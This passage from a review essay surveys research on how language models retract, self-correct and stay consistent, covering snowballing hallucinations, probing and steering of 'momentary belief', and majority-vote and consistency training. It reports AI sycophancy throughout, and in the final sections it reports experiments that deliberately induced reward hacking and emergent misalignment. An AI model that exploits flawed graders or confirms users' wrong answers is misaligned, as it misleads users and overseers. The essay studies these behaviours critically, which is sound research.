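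Coding tasks had the lowest success rate, 24.4%, compared with 69.3% for writing. They also showed the most traces of the abandoned interpretation. An early assumption about what a program should do can affect many parts of the code, so correcting it can require many changes. In a separate test, models acknowledged the correction in 93.5% of coding cases but revised their work in only 86.4%. This is direct evidence that models can acknowledge a mistake without resolving it, although in this test the user, not the model, had noticed the problem.

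In a small test, telling the models to discard their earlier assumptions and start again from the clarified request raised success from 17.5% to 27.5%. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the two models under test, found no traces of the old interpretation. The result fits Krabbe's point that withdrawing a statement may require withdrawing others that depended on it.

Summarising a conversation doesn't reliably solve the problem. In another of the tests, replacing the dialogue with a summary raised success from 43.2% to 48.7%, but the answers contained more traces of the wrong interpretation. The researchers found that 62.5% of the summaries presented an unresolved question as settled, which can make a model's guess look like an established fact.

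### Whether one mistake leads to another

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour in one turn makes the same behaviour more likely in the next. They gave three open models sequences of related questions and recorded whether each reply contained a factual error, a refusal or sycophantic agreement.

Their measure adds the probability that a behaviour continues once it has occurred to the probability that it stays absent once it has been absent. For errors, this sum can also be written as:

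1 + P(error after an error) − P(error after a right answer)

A sum of 1 means the previous answer makes no difference. For factual errors the sums were 1.12 and 1.13, so an error was 12 to 13 percentage points more likely after another error than after a correct answer.

Part of this persistence may come from the questions rather than the conversation. Questions on the same topic are often similarly hard, so a model that knows little about a topic will make several errors in a row even if it can't see its earlier replies. When the researchers shuffled the questions, most of the persistence disappeared. They concluded that a model's earlier replies influence it more when the conversation stays on one topic. But shuffling also separates questions of similar difficulty, which would reduce runs of errors even if the earlier replies had no influence.

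A better test keeps the question the same and varies what came before it. The researchers did this with one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B. The next table shows how much difference the previous reply made in each test, in percentage points calculated from the published probabilities. Each range covers two sets of questions.

| Behaviour | Related questions, average of three models | Same question after different replies, Llama 3.1 8B |
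|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 12–13 | about 3 |
| Refusals | 57–59 | 5–17 |
| Sycophancy | 14–33 | 13–20 |

The columns cover different models and questions, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, the much smaller differences for errors and refusals in the second test suggest that much of the first result is explained by the questions being similar. Sycophancy persisted more strongly, so a model that has already given way to a user who keeps disputing its answers may be somewhat more likely to do so again.

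Simhi and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity when a behaviour was present and when it was absent. The greater the difference, the more the behaviour tended to persist, with a rank correlation of 0.78. They call this a "geometric trap". But in the shuffled conversations, the differences were about as large and the behaviour persisted much less, so a large difference isn't enough to make a behaviour persist.

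### Copying, evidence or a drive for consistency

Kumaran and colleagues attribute choice-supportive bias to a drive for self-consistency. A simpler explanation would be that the model just repeats "My answer is b" when it reads it in the transcript. To test this, they asked which of two numbers was even, a question easy enough for the model to get right every time, and showed it a wrong answer as its own. The model changed this planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when shown its real answer.

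The model's output therefore depended on the question as well as on its earlier answer. But it still kept an obvious error about a quarter of the time. Copying could matter more on harder questions, where the model has less basis for rejecting the earlier answer.

To test whether the bias arises because models give more weight to what they read in a conversation than to what they learned in training, the researchers invented a set of cities and listed 400 latitudes in the prompt, so that the model could read the facts as well as its earlier answer. The bias remained about as strong. The model changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when the earlier answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

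The bias disappeared when the researchers told the model that the earlier answer came from another model of similar size. The model changed that answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This is the researchers' main evidence that models stick to an answer because it is their own.

However, the prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown. A model that treats the transcript as evidence would therefore have good reason to ignore the other model's answer and still give some weight to its own, though it might give its own too much. Suppose a model is 75% confident, or 3 to 1, and counts its earlier answer as a second, independent opinion of the same quality. Its odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%. The increase is a mistake because both opinions come from the same knowledge, but a model could make this mistake without any drive to be consistent.

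This kind of double counting would produce a rise of 15 points in the example, close to the 21 points of overconfidence in the experiment. Kumaran and colleagues suggest something similar, that a visible answer stands in for the evidence that produced it. A fairer test would tell the model that the answer came from another, equally accurate model. If the bias came back, the better explanation would be that the model treats answers as evidence.

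The speaker's label matters in other settings too. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models and found that they were up to 26% more confident in an answer labeled as their own than in the same answer labeled as a user's. Labeling a model's answer as the user's made the model's confidence more accurate, so at least some of the extra confidence was unjustified. But models may have learned in training that users' answers are less reliable than their own, in which case the label affects their confidence because it is evidence of quality.

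Lehr and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim about consistency in *Kernels of Selfhood*. They had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then measured its attitude to him. The attitude shifted toward the essay's position, and shifted more when the prompt appeared to let the model choose which essay to write. People show a similar pattern, which psychologists explain by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own attitudes.

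A sceptic can explain the basic shift without assuming that the model feels discomfort. The essay is in the transcript, and a page of praise for someone is likely to make the model's next statement about them more favourable, whoever wrote the praise. The effect of choice is harder to explain this way, but offering a choice also changes the prompt, and a model trained on human writing could reproduce a well-documented human pattern without having the motive behind it. Attributing the same essay to another writer would help to distinguish these explanations.

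A model's stated confidence may also reflect its readiness to stand by an answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence. Later they saw the answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". For four models that didn't reason before answering, the ratings usually predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The probabilities the models gave the options generally showed no such gap.

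If a model has given two dates for a bridge, asking how sure it is of each may therefore show which one it is inclined to keep, but not which is more likely to be true. However, the models in Kumaran's experiment said "I don't know" 3 to 22 percentage points more often after wrong answers than after right ones.

In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) found no clear rise in three models' confidence over a conversation, though a general drive for consistency might also be expected to produce one. Each model answered a question and then received four neutral requests, such as to elaborate. From the first turn to the fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points on average. GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.1, changes too small to distinguish from chance.

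The fall in Claude's confidence came almost entirely from open-ended questions, where confidence dropped 9.4 points. Confidence in factual answers didn't change for any model, but it was already close to 100% and had almost no room to rise. The study used only 15 questions per model, five of them open-ended, and one follow-up request was for the model to say what it was least confident about, which could itself have prompted doubt.

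## Unprompted retraction and the internal signals that predict it

In most of the experiments so far, a message from the user gave the model a chance to change its answer. A model can also retract an answer within the same reply, before anyone responds. Schegloff and colleagues describe this as the earliest opportunity for repair in human conversation. Experiments on such retractions come closer than the others to testing unaided noticing, although the model usually has to notice a mistake rather than a conflict between two of its own statements.

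### False facts in support of a wrong answer

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 whether certain numbers were prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. The models often gave a wrong answer and then made up a fact to support it. GPT-4, for example, answered that 9677 is not prime and then claimed that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685.

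The researchers then asked the same model about each made-up fact in a new session. ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The researchers called the pattern snowballing, because one mistake leads the model to make others it would not otherwise make.

More than 95% of the replies began with "yes" or "no". The proposed explanation is that the limited computation a model does before each word is too little to work out whether a large number is prime, so its first word is partly a guess. The words that follow then tend to agree with it. Telling the models to think step by step before answering removed all the errors about senators and most of the others. When a model still got the answer wrong, though, its reasoning nearly always contained a snowballed error.

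The correct answer to most of the checking questions was "no", so a model that tended to say "no" would have seemed good at recognising its errors. That tendency can't be the whole explanation, because every wrong answer about senators and flights was a "yes".

### Asking a model to review its answer

A model that can recognise its errors in a new session might also correct them if asked to review its work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They studied intrinsic self-correction, their term for revision without outside information. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again in light of the review. The table shows how often the models were right on school maths problems.

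| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Some earlier papers reported gains from self-correction, but their methods used the answer key to decide when to stop, so a model never had the chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3% with the key, but without it, the model changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The losses for the strongest models are less certain, since GPT-4 was tested on only 200 problems and got 13 fewer right after self-correction.

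Asking a model to review its answer also mildly challenges that answer, and the wording of the request affected the results. Llama 2's accuracy after one review was 58.0% when the researchers asked it to verify its answer and explain, compared with 43.5% when they asked it to report any serious problems.

Answering again from scratch worked better than reviewing. A majority vote among nine separate answers from GPT-3.5 was right 88.2% of the time, while a debate between copies of the model, which also used nine responses, was right 83.0% of the time. This fits the earlier calculation, in which another answer helps most when its errors are independent of the errors in previous answers.

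Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested error detection separately from error correction. Three models attempted 500 of the more complex school maths problems. Li then showed each model its own wrong solutions, asking in one test whether each was correct and in another for a corrected version.

| Model | Wrong solutions (of 500) | Called wrong | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 (57%) | 5 (17%) |
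| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 137 (82%) | 45 (27%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 (10%) | 43 (29%) |

The most accurate model corrected the smallest share of its errors, which Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox. Li proposes that a stronger model's remaining errors are deeper, such as misunderstanding the problem, while weaker models make more arithmetic slips. The evidence is thin, since DeepSeek would have matched GPT-3.5 if it had corrected three more solutions. The models also classified their own errors, which is a doubtful method when testing how well they understand those errors.

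Claude corrected almost three times as many solutions as it called wrong, presumably by working through the problems again. So a model can correct an error that it would not report when asked. GPT-3.5 called most of its wrong solutions wrong but corrected few. Its detection score may overstate its ability to spot errors, because the test included only wrong solutions, and a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100%.

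### Retraction that nobody asks for

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) studies whether models take back wrong answers without being asked to check them. It counts a reply as a retraction if the model immediately acknowledges that its answer was wrong, whether or not it then gives a correct one.

The researchers used questions that models often get wrong, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it in a separate session where she was born. They kept a wrong answer for the test only if the model's replies to these follow-up questions contradicted it, to ensure that the model knew enough to recognise the mistake. In a second set of questions, they named a celebrity's parent and asked who that person's child was. They also included right answers, to detect models that retracted too much.

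In the test, the model received the question and its own reply up to and including the name, and continued from there. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the model took back. Precision is the share of its retractions in which the answer was wrong.

| Model | Birthplace questions: recall | Birthplace questions: precision | Celebrity questions: recall | Celebrity questions: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
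| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 90.1% | 14.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 88.2% | 2.9% | 96.7% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13.2% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 88.2% |

The models rarely retracted an answer, but they were usually right when they did. Size may help, since the much larger Llama 3.1 70B had a recall of 53.0% and a precision of 91.3% on birthplace questions.

The phrasing of the question had about as large an effect. The 8B Llama model's recall rose to 46.1% when the question began with "Can you name". It fell to 5.8% when the question asked "Which" person was born in the city and added "Just name one". Asking for only a name may therefore make the model less likely to retract a wrong one.

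### Reading a model's momentary belief

The checking questions show what a model can say about Clinton's birthplace when asked, but this may not be what influenced the model when it wrote her name. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises a similar objection to experiments in which a model is asked to pick a secret word and later reveal it. The model's reply may show only which word it favours at that point, not one it chose earlier.

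Yang and Jia therefore looked at the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. To find the weights, they trained a probe on each layer of the model to tell right answers from wrong ones, using 2,400 answers to general-knowledge questions, split evenly between the two. None of this training material involved retraction.

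They then applied the probes to the test answers, reading the activations just after the name. The resulting score, the model's "momentary belief", estimates whether the model internally treats the answer it has just given as true. "Belief" here means only this score.

The researchers trained the probes to separate right answers from wrong ones, but the scores did this poorly. They were much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. This is probably because all the wrong answers in the test were ones the model had produced itself. For example, a politician's association with New York may be enough for a model to name her and internally treat the answer as true. The fact that she was born elsewhere plays no part unless the model goes on to write about her birthplace.

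The probe results suggest that the models failed to retract wrong answers because they internally treated those answers as true, rather than because they treated them as false and didn't say so.

A low score is also different from uncertainty. Yang and Jia tried three measures of uncertainty, including how much the model's answers varied when it answered the same question five times. These measures barely predicted retraction, scoring between 0.505 and 0.533 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

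### Changing the belief by steering

To test whether momentary belief causes retraction, the researchers changed it directly, a method called steering. They averaged a layer's activations after right answers (h⁺) and after wrong answers (h⁻) to general-knowledge questions. The difference between the averages gives a direction, v, which they added to the activations (h) for a new answer or subtracted from them:

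v = h⁺ − h⁻

h′ = h + αv to steer towards belief, or h′ = h − αv to steer towards disbelief

The number α sets the strength of the steering, which Yang and Jia applied only at the end of the answer. Across all three models and both sets of questions, steering towards disbelief led to retraction more than 70% of the time, while steering towards belief almost eliminated it.

The next table shows what this meant for Llama 3.1 8B on birthplace questions. The counts follow from the published recall and precision.

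| Condition | Wrong answers retracted (of 601) | Right answers retracted (of 601) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 155 | 17 |
| Steered towards disbelief | 557 | 523 |
| Steered towards belief | 4 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | 508 | 142 |

Steering the model towards disbelief made it take back nearly all its answers. The experiment is good evidence that momentary belief affects retraction, but this kind of steering would be a poor remedy because it didn't help the model tell wrong answers from right ones.

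Yang and Jia chose the layers and strengths by testing ten wrong answers for settings that produced naturally worded retractions, so the size of the effect partly reflects that choice. But the same settings also worked on the celebrity questions and on differently worded prompts. A direction calculated from the model's own retractions worked less well on the celebrity questions and often produced odd replies, such as naming the "friend" of the person the model had just given as the answer.

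The method had some effect on reasoning too. The researchers took 188 maths solutions in which the 8B Llama model had made a mistake and applied steering around the first wrong word. The model reached the right answer in 71 cases after steering towards disbelief, but also in 33 cases after steering towards belief, so simply disturbing the model at that point may account for part of the gain.

### How disbelief leads to a retraction

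Steering affected whether the model kept writing. Llama 3.1 8B ended its sentence or reply right after the name in 74% of the birthplace cases, which left no room for a retraction. Steering towards disbelief reduced this to 0.2%. The model instead tended to add details such as a birthplace, which could reveal the mistake.

Yang and Jia also kept the model writing by adding "is" after the name. Without steering, this raised recall on the birthplace questions from 25.8% to 57.4%, although precision fell to 82.5%. It made almost no difference on the celebrity questions. Stopping early can't explain the results for Qwen, which almost never stopped after the name and still retracted only 11.2% of its wrong birthplace answers.

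Steering also changed the information that later words drew from the answer. Language models use a mechanism called attention to bring information from earlier words into the ones they are writing. Attention weights determine how much each earlier word counts, and value vectors carry the information. Yang and Jia copied either the weights or the value vectors from a steered run into an unsteered one, keeping the added "is". Copying the weights raised recall on birthplace questions from 57.4% to only 59.4%, while copying the value vectors raised it to 97.8%, about as much as full steering. Disbelief therefore seems to work mainly by changing how the model represents its answer, rather than by increasing its attention to the answer.

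The researchers also fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on examples, to add "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer" after a name. It then took back far more wrong answers, but also more right ones, as the table above shows. The original probes also tracked the truth of its answers more closely after this training, so the model seems to have learned more than a new phrase, though the test questions were the same kind as those in training.

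### Errors in the model's text and in the user's

Yang and Jia tested a model's mistakes only in its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same error in two places. In one condition, the model's reply to "What is 1 + 1?" began with "The answer is 3", and the model continued from there. In the other, the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer. Most of the errors were in maths solutions longer than this example.

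Tsui measures what he calls the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0 means the error's location makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own text. The average for 14 open models was 0.645. Claude Sonnet 4, which was newer than most of them, scored 0.414.

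Moving the error from the model's text to the user's also lets the model start a new reply instead of continuing one that may look finished, as Tsui acknowledges. Llama often stopped right after its answer in Yang and Jia's experiment, so the new reply could matter as much as who wrote the error. Models place extra confidence in answers labeled as their own, which is consistent with the blind spot, but that comparison doesn't isolate it.

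The blind spot is also much easier to demonstrate with planted errors than with natural ones. When Tsui moved models' own errors into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Snowballed facts were far easier to recognise, perhaps because each checking question covered one simple claim. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends reviewing a model's work in a new session, where the work appears as outside text, but Tsui's low figures suggest that this alone would miss most natural errors.

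Tsui also found a direction in the activations of two small models that separated errors in the user's message from errors in the model's own text. Steering the models as if the error had come from the user made them correct more of their own errors. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without steering, reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. "Wait" barely moved the activations along that direction, so it seems to work differently. All the test items contained an error, so the results don't show how many right answers "Wait" would lead models to overturn.

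### "Wait" in reasoning models

Models trained to reason before replying often write "wait" unprompted. Tsui found little or no blind spot in most of the reasoning models he tested. For example, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning recovered from 91.6% of planted maths errors in its own text and 88.9% of those in the user's message. On trivial questions, an 8B version recovered from only 46.2% of errors in its own text but 90.6% of those in the user's message.

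On problems where models make their own mistakes, "wait" seldom leads to a different answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined the reasoning of eight models on five sets of maths problems and compared each possible answer a model reached with the next one. The answer stayed the same in over 90% of cases, and changes from a wrong answer to a right one usually made up less than 2%. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the total and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

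These figures understate what rechecking can do, because a model whose first answer is right has nothing to correct. If the first answer is right 80% of the time, a gain of 3 points means rechecking fixed a net 15% of the wrong answers. The method also misses any mistake that a model fixes before reaching its first answer. Still, the models rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where they had more errors to find.

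The word "wait" is a poor sign that a model has found an error. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models that question a correct answer and then confirm it. In these passages, "wait" was the second word in 38% of the sentences that began with "But".

Real changes of approach can also be a sign of a wrong answer. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, trained three small models to reason about maths problems, crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and collected more than a million pieces of reasoning. A model changed its approach partway through in about 6.3% of them, and these usually had lower accuracy than the rest. The changes may not have caused the errors, since a model is more likely to change its approach on a problem it is already failing to solve.

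Prompting the model to reconsider worked better when the researchers chose the moment. They measured uncertainty by how widely the model spread its probabilities over the possible next words. When they added a sentence beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider" to the most uncertain fifth of responses, accuracy on a standard set of maths problems rose by 8.41 percentage points. Uncertainty was therefore useful for deciding when a model should recheck its reasoning, though it had barely predicted when Llama would retract a name.

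### When a model says that it does not know

A model that doubts its answer and has no better one can say that it doesn't know. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes this decision as one in which the model compares its confidence with a threshold. The model tends to abstain when its confidence is below the threshold. The earlier rule for when a guess is worthwhile also uses a threshold, but it applies to the probability that the answer is right, and a model's confidence can be a poor estimate of that probability.

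Kumaran's experiment on stated confidence also included four reasoning models. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, the ratings were again better at predicting whether a model would stand by its answer or say "I don't know" than whether the answer was right.

Kumaran then trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations just after it had answered, before it received the instruction to choose. A probe predicted the later decision with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.66 for whether the answer was right. The score for the decision was only 0.68 when the activations came from the end of the question, before the model had answered. Most of the signal therefore appears once the model has answered. Steering the model along a direction associated with low stated confidence made it abstain more often.

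This resembles Yang and Jia's finding, since in both cases an internal state just after the answer predicts what the model does next better than it predicts whether the answer is true. The two states may not be the same, though, because Kumaran's probe was trained on the model's decisions and Yang and Jia's only on true and false answers.

A model that relies on such a signal will stand by errors it is confident about. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found a similar pattern with anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt shifts a model's estimate. Confident models resisted the number equally well whether they were right or wrong. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) found that models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. If abstention works the same way, a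 model will say "I don't know" when its confidence is low, including in some cases where its answer is right, and will still give wrong answers it is confident about. Owusu and Feldman measured numerical estimates, though, not abstention.

How often a model abstains also depends on its training and instructions. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traces models' reluctance to express uncertainty to a bias against such expressions among the people who rated answers during training. In Kumaran's experiment, models withheld between 4% and 83% of their answers, depending on the model and the questions, and generally withheld fewer when the prompt left out a warning to be careful.

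In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations just after an answer predicted whether it would detect an error when asked to verify that answer, beyond what its stated confidence predicted. The activations also predicted which errors the model could correct, which neither its stated confidence nor the probabilities it gave to its answers could do. In principle, these activations could help a model choose between reworking the question and abstaining.

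## Whether training for consistency locks in errors

Training a model to agree with itself can reduce contradictions, but if the model settles on a wrong answer, the training may lock in the error by making it harder to correct. It may also remove a useful warning, because when two answers conflict, at least one must be wrong. Most of the evidence concerns how training changes a model's answers. Little of it covers whether the model notices a contradiction in conversation or how it resolves one.

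### Early dialogue systems

Researchers first trained for consistency to keep chatbots in character. Dialogue NLI, a 2019 dataset by Sean Welleck and colleagues, labels pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. A model trained on those labels could check a chatbot's possible replies and rank contradictory ones lower. In 2020, Margaret Li and colleagues applied unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of contradictory replies. DECODE, a 2021 dataset by Yixin Nie and colleagues, added conversations in which people deliberately wrote a line that contradicted the same speaker's earlier statements.

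These systems ran little risk of locking in a falsehood, because many of the statements described an invented character. If the character has two dogs, nothing outside the text can show that the number is wrong. But a chatbot can give the same opening date for a real bridge every time and still be wrong.

Developers still train models on consistent conversations. *ConsistentChat* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on conversation tests after training on more consistent dialogues than after training on less consistent ones.

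### What modern consistency training rewards

Newer methods usually need no labels, because they use the model's own outputs as the standard. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general objective as a quantity to minimise:

L = E[d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))]

Here x is a question, and τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of wording it or of sampling an answer. The function f gives the model's answer or its internal activity, d measures how far apart the two results are, and E averages this distance over many questions. L is zero when the two results always match.

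This formula does not use the correct answer, so a model that dates the bridge to 1932 under every wording of the question gets a perfect score even if the bridge opened in 1933.

### How a majority vote can strengthen a wrong answer

Majority voting is a simple way to train without labels. The model answers a question several times, and the most common answer becomes the target for training.

Suppose the question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A majority vote of three answers is right if at least two of them are right, which has a probability of 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. The next table gives the results for larger votes, and for a question on which the model is right 40% of the time.

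| Single answer right | Vote of 3 right | Vote of 9 right | Vote of 101 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | about 73% | about 98% |
| 40% | 35.2% | about 27% | about 2% |

Training on the vote strengthens whichever answer already leads. As an idealised case, suppose each round of training makes a single answer as accurate as a vote of three was before that round. Over five rounds, accuracy on the first question rises from 60% to 64.8%, 71.6%, 80.3%, 89.9% and 97.2%, while accuracy on the second falls from 40% to 2.8%.

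Average accuracy can rise even as training locks in errors. If a model is right 60% of the time on seven questions and 40% on three others, its average is 54%. After enough rounds of training, it always gets the seven right and the three wrong, for an average of 70%. A user who repeated one of the three questions before training had a 40% chance of a right answer each time and might have noticed that the replies conflicted, but after training the user gets the same wrong answer every time.

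*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of a wrong majority vote. One is chance, when the answer the model gives most often doesn't win the vote among the sampled answers. For m samples, each with probability ρ of being right, the probability of this is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²), which shrinks quickly as m grows. The other is that the model's most common answer is wrong, which more samples can't fix.

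Wang and colleagues' training method makes more cautious updates when the vote among the model's answers is close. This reduces the harm from chance errors, but when a model is consistently wrong, the vote is decisive and the method treats the wrong answer as reliable. They acknowledge that identifying a wrong majority generally requires outside information.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, was trained on its own majority votes and ended up answering "1" to almost every question. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, while its training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 because its answers now nearly always agreed.

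The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also notes that training on majority votes can help at first and then collapse. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer was wrong much more often on harder questions. It describes a feedback loop in which each update makes the wrong answer more frequent, and so more likely to win the next vote. To counter this, it proposes giving more weight to answers that pass a check, which adds evidence from outside the vote.

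### Why wrong votes often do less harm

The voting example treats each question separately, but a real training step combines adjustments from many questions and applies them to the whole model. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that at practical batch sizes, a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore has little direct effect on the question that produced it. The effect of wrong votes depends mainly on whether they push the model in a common direction.

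If 256 adjustments of equal size point in unrelated directions, their sum is typically only about 16 times as large as one of them (the square root of 256), compared with 256 times as large if they all point the same way. Whatever the correct votes have in common therefore tends to outweigh unrelated errors.

Wilson and colleagues measured this in five models working on maths problems. On average, updates based on majority votes pointed in the same direction as updates based on the correct answers. In the first batch for one model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, yet the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

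The researchers also tested corrupted versions of the correct labels. Flipping up to 30% of them at random left the direction of the update unchanged, but flipping the same share by a rule that targeted the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones destroyed it.

This helps to explain why, in earlier work that the paper cites, training on votes raised the majority-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of maths problems from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training only strengthened the leading answer to each question, the majority answers would have stayed the same.

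Lock-in is therefore more likely when many errors have a common source. Wilson and colleagues give the examples of widely held misconceptions and of questions that come up so often in training that errors on them accumulate. The habit of answering "1" is another example, since it would push the model the same way on every question. But the measurements describe single updates at various points in training, and a model trained on correct answers still ended up with better majority answers than one trained on votes. The measurements also come from maths, so they don't show how often a model's factual errors have a common source.

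### Seven methods and four induced faults

Africa and Mani tested whether consistency training makes existing faults better or worse. They fine-tuned seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults. They then applied one of seven consistency methods and measured how often the fault appeared before and after.

| Method | Training target |
|---|---|
| Self-confidence | Of three answers, the one with the highest average probability |
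| Diverse decoding | Of three answers sampled in different ways, the one a separate model ranks highest |
| Multi-view consistency | The model's usual answer, if it matches its answer in at least one other format |
| Self-refinement | The model's revision of its own draft |
| Self-rewarding | The model's answer, with its own score for that answer attached |
| Bias-augmented consistency training | The answer to a neutral question, as the target when the question includes a misleading cue |
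| Activation consistency training | The internal activity on a neutral question, as the target when the question includes a misleading cue |

The effect depended on the fault.

| Fault | What the model did | Runs in which the fault became less common |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Gave harmful answers on many subjects after training on risky financial advice | 115 of 160 (72%) |
| Reward hacking | Exploited flaws in the way a task was graded | 111 of 175 (63%) |
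| Spurious correlation | Rated restaurant reviews as positive if they mentioned the ambiance | 86 of 173 (50%) |
| Sycophancy | Confirmed a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem | 43 of 174 (25%) |

The paper reports a total of 602 runs, but these counts add up to 682. The total apparently includes only 80 of the 160 runs that used the last two methods.

To induce sycophancy, the researchers trained models on about 20 examples in which a user proposed the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. In the test, the user proposed a wrong answer, such as 8 for 48 and 18 (the correct answer is 6). The models had learned to confirm whatever the user said, and consistency training usually strengthened this tendency.

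The five methods that generate training examples lowered reward hacking in the smaller models by an average of 9.1 percentage points and raised sycophancy by an average of 4.2 points. Activation consistency training had much larger effects. It reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs, by an average of 55.2 points, but sycophancy fell in only two of 20 runs and rose by 18.8 points on average.

Africa and Mani suggest that the difference depends on how stable each fault is. Sycophantic replies followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. Training for agreement would then reinforce the stable behaviour and weaken the unstable one, much as voting favours the most common answer. They compared training examples produced by 8B and 70B models and found that the examples differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is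 indirect because it compares two models rather than one model's answers to different wordings of the same prompt.

The pattern may also change with model size. In ten runs with 70B models, reward hacking never fell and rose by an average of 23.0 points, while emergent misalignment fell in every run. The researchers treat these results as exploratory.

### Whether selecting answers causes the effect

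Several of the methods generate a few candidate answers and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove a proposition about when this makes a fault more common. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s has the fault. If the method picks the best of k answers, the fault rate among the selected answers is:

E[η(highest of k scores)]

The highest of several scores tends to be higher than a single score. If η rises with the score, selection therefore makes the fault more common, and a larger k strengthens this effect. Selection makes the fault less common if η falls with the score, and has no effect if η is flat.

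For example, suppose 60% of the answers with scores in the top half are faulty, compared with 40% in the bottom half. A randomly chosen answer is faulty 50% of the time. The highest-scoring of three random answers comes from the top half unless all three are in the bottom half, which has a probability of 1/8. The selected answer is therefore faulty with probability 7/8 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 0.4, or 57.5%. If 50% of the answers in each half were faulty, the rate would remain 50%.

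When the researchers estimated η from actual answers, most curves were nearly flat, varying by less than 10 points. Selection should therefore have had little effect, yet the fault rates often changed considerably. In tests of reward hacking with one 8B model, generating a single answer, which leaves nothing to select, worked about as well as choosing among several. With self-rewarding, a single answer reduced the fault by 22.0%, while choosing among eight had no effect.

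The researchers concluded that the main cause was a shift in the kind of text the model was trained on. Fine-tuning a model on its own answers to a new set of questions can change its behaviour even if nobody filters the answers.

To test this, Africa and Mani trained models on one answer per question, with no scoring or selection. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these 20 runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, which suggests that self-training alone can explain much of the improvement. Sycophancy changed by an average of −0.7 points, whereas the selection methods mostly raised it. They take this as evidence that selecting or revising answers contributes to the rise.

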